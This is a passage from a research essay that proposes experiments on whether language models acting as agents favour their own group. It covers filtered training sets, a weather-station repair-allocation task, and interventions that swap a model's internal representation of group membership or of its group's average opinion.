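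Prama and colleagues say that their results don't show that models have social identities. They traced how certain words affect the tone of the next word, without assigning the models to a team. Information about an agent's place on the Blue team could be stored quite differently. They also cite earlier work that found political ideology represented as a direction in a model's internal activity, meaning a pattern that researchers can strengthen or weaken. The same method could be used to look for team membership.

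### An experiment on both text and internals

A decisive experiment would control what a model learns about groups and then intervene on its representation of its own group. Researchers would train three models of the same design from scratch:

- an ordinary model, trained on a broad collection of text;
- a conflict-free model, trained on the same text without passages in which people favour their own group or attack another;
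- a control model, trained on the same text with an equal amount of randomly chosen material removed.

Researchers would have to remove accounts of minimal group experiments from all three collections, so that no model could repeat the known result from its training text. The conflict-free text should still describe teams, families and nations, because a model that hasn't learned what group membership is can't favour its own group. All three models would then receive the same instruction tuning, with no examples about rival groups.

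This would be expensive, which is why Hu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models instead. Filtering the text well would also be hard, because loyalty to one's own side is part of most sports reports and war stories, and many passages express it indirectly. If the conflict-free model still showed favouritism, a critic could blame the passages that the filter missed. Training more models, each with a different amount of such text removed, would show whether favouritism fell towards zero as the filter improved.

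The test should look as little like a psychology experiment as possible. For example, agents could schedule repairs for weather stations in two networks with meaningless names. Each agent would divide repair hours between a station in its own network and one in the other, and some divisions would leave its own station worse off. Some choices should be between more hours for the agent's network and a bigger lead over the other network. Chen's method of matched decisions would work well.

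To find the representation of membership, researchers would compare the model's internal activity on prompts that differ only in which network the agent belongs to. They would also have to vary the other agents' networks independently, because otherwise they might find a representation of the network's name, which would be active whenever the prompt mentioned that name.

Suppressing the representation could be misleading, because an agent that could no longer tell which station was in its own network would stop favouring that station whether or not it had anything like an identity. Researchers should therefore also swap the representation, so that an agent whose prompt places it in one network represents itself as a member of the other, and check that it can still say which network each station belongs to. If membership has the effects the theories predict, the agent should now favour the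 other network's station and trust answers from that network's agents more.

| Favouritism without conflict in the training text | Effect of swapping membership in the ordinary model | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Allocations and trust both follow the new membership | The model learned a general process from text about conflict |
| Disappears | Little or no effect | The model learned to reproduce group behaviour, without using its own membership |
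| Remains | Allocations and trust both follow the new membership | The process can develop without examples of conflict, perhaps from text about cooperation |
| Remains | Little or no effect | Something else is responsible, such as a hint in the prompt |

These explanations assume that the control model behaves like the ordinary one. If the control model also stopped showing favouritism, the loss of training text in general would be enough to explain the change.

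Role-play could also produce the results in the first row, because a model that plays a loyal member may track its character's group. To test this, researchers could apply the same swap while the model writes a story about somebody else. If the loyalty of the story's character also changes, the model uses one representation for any group member, which would support the causal claim about social identity but not the psychological one.

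To test group polarization, researchers would instead intervene on the agent's representation of what the others think. They could make an agent whose own position is +1 represent its group's average as +2, without changing the arguments in its context. Conformity alone would move the agent no further than +2, but social comparison could move it past that.

Researchers could first try the interventions on the six instruction-tuned models of modest size, including OLMo, in which Lee found favouritism. They could look for a representation of group membership in these models and swap it. If the swap had no effect on whom the agents complimented or trusted, there would be much less reason to pay for training three models from scratch.
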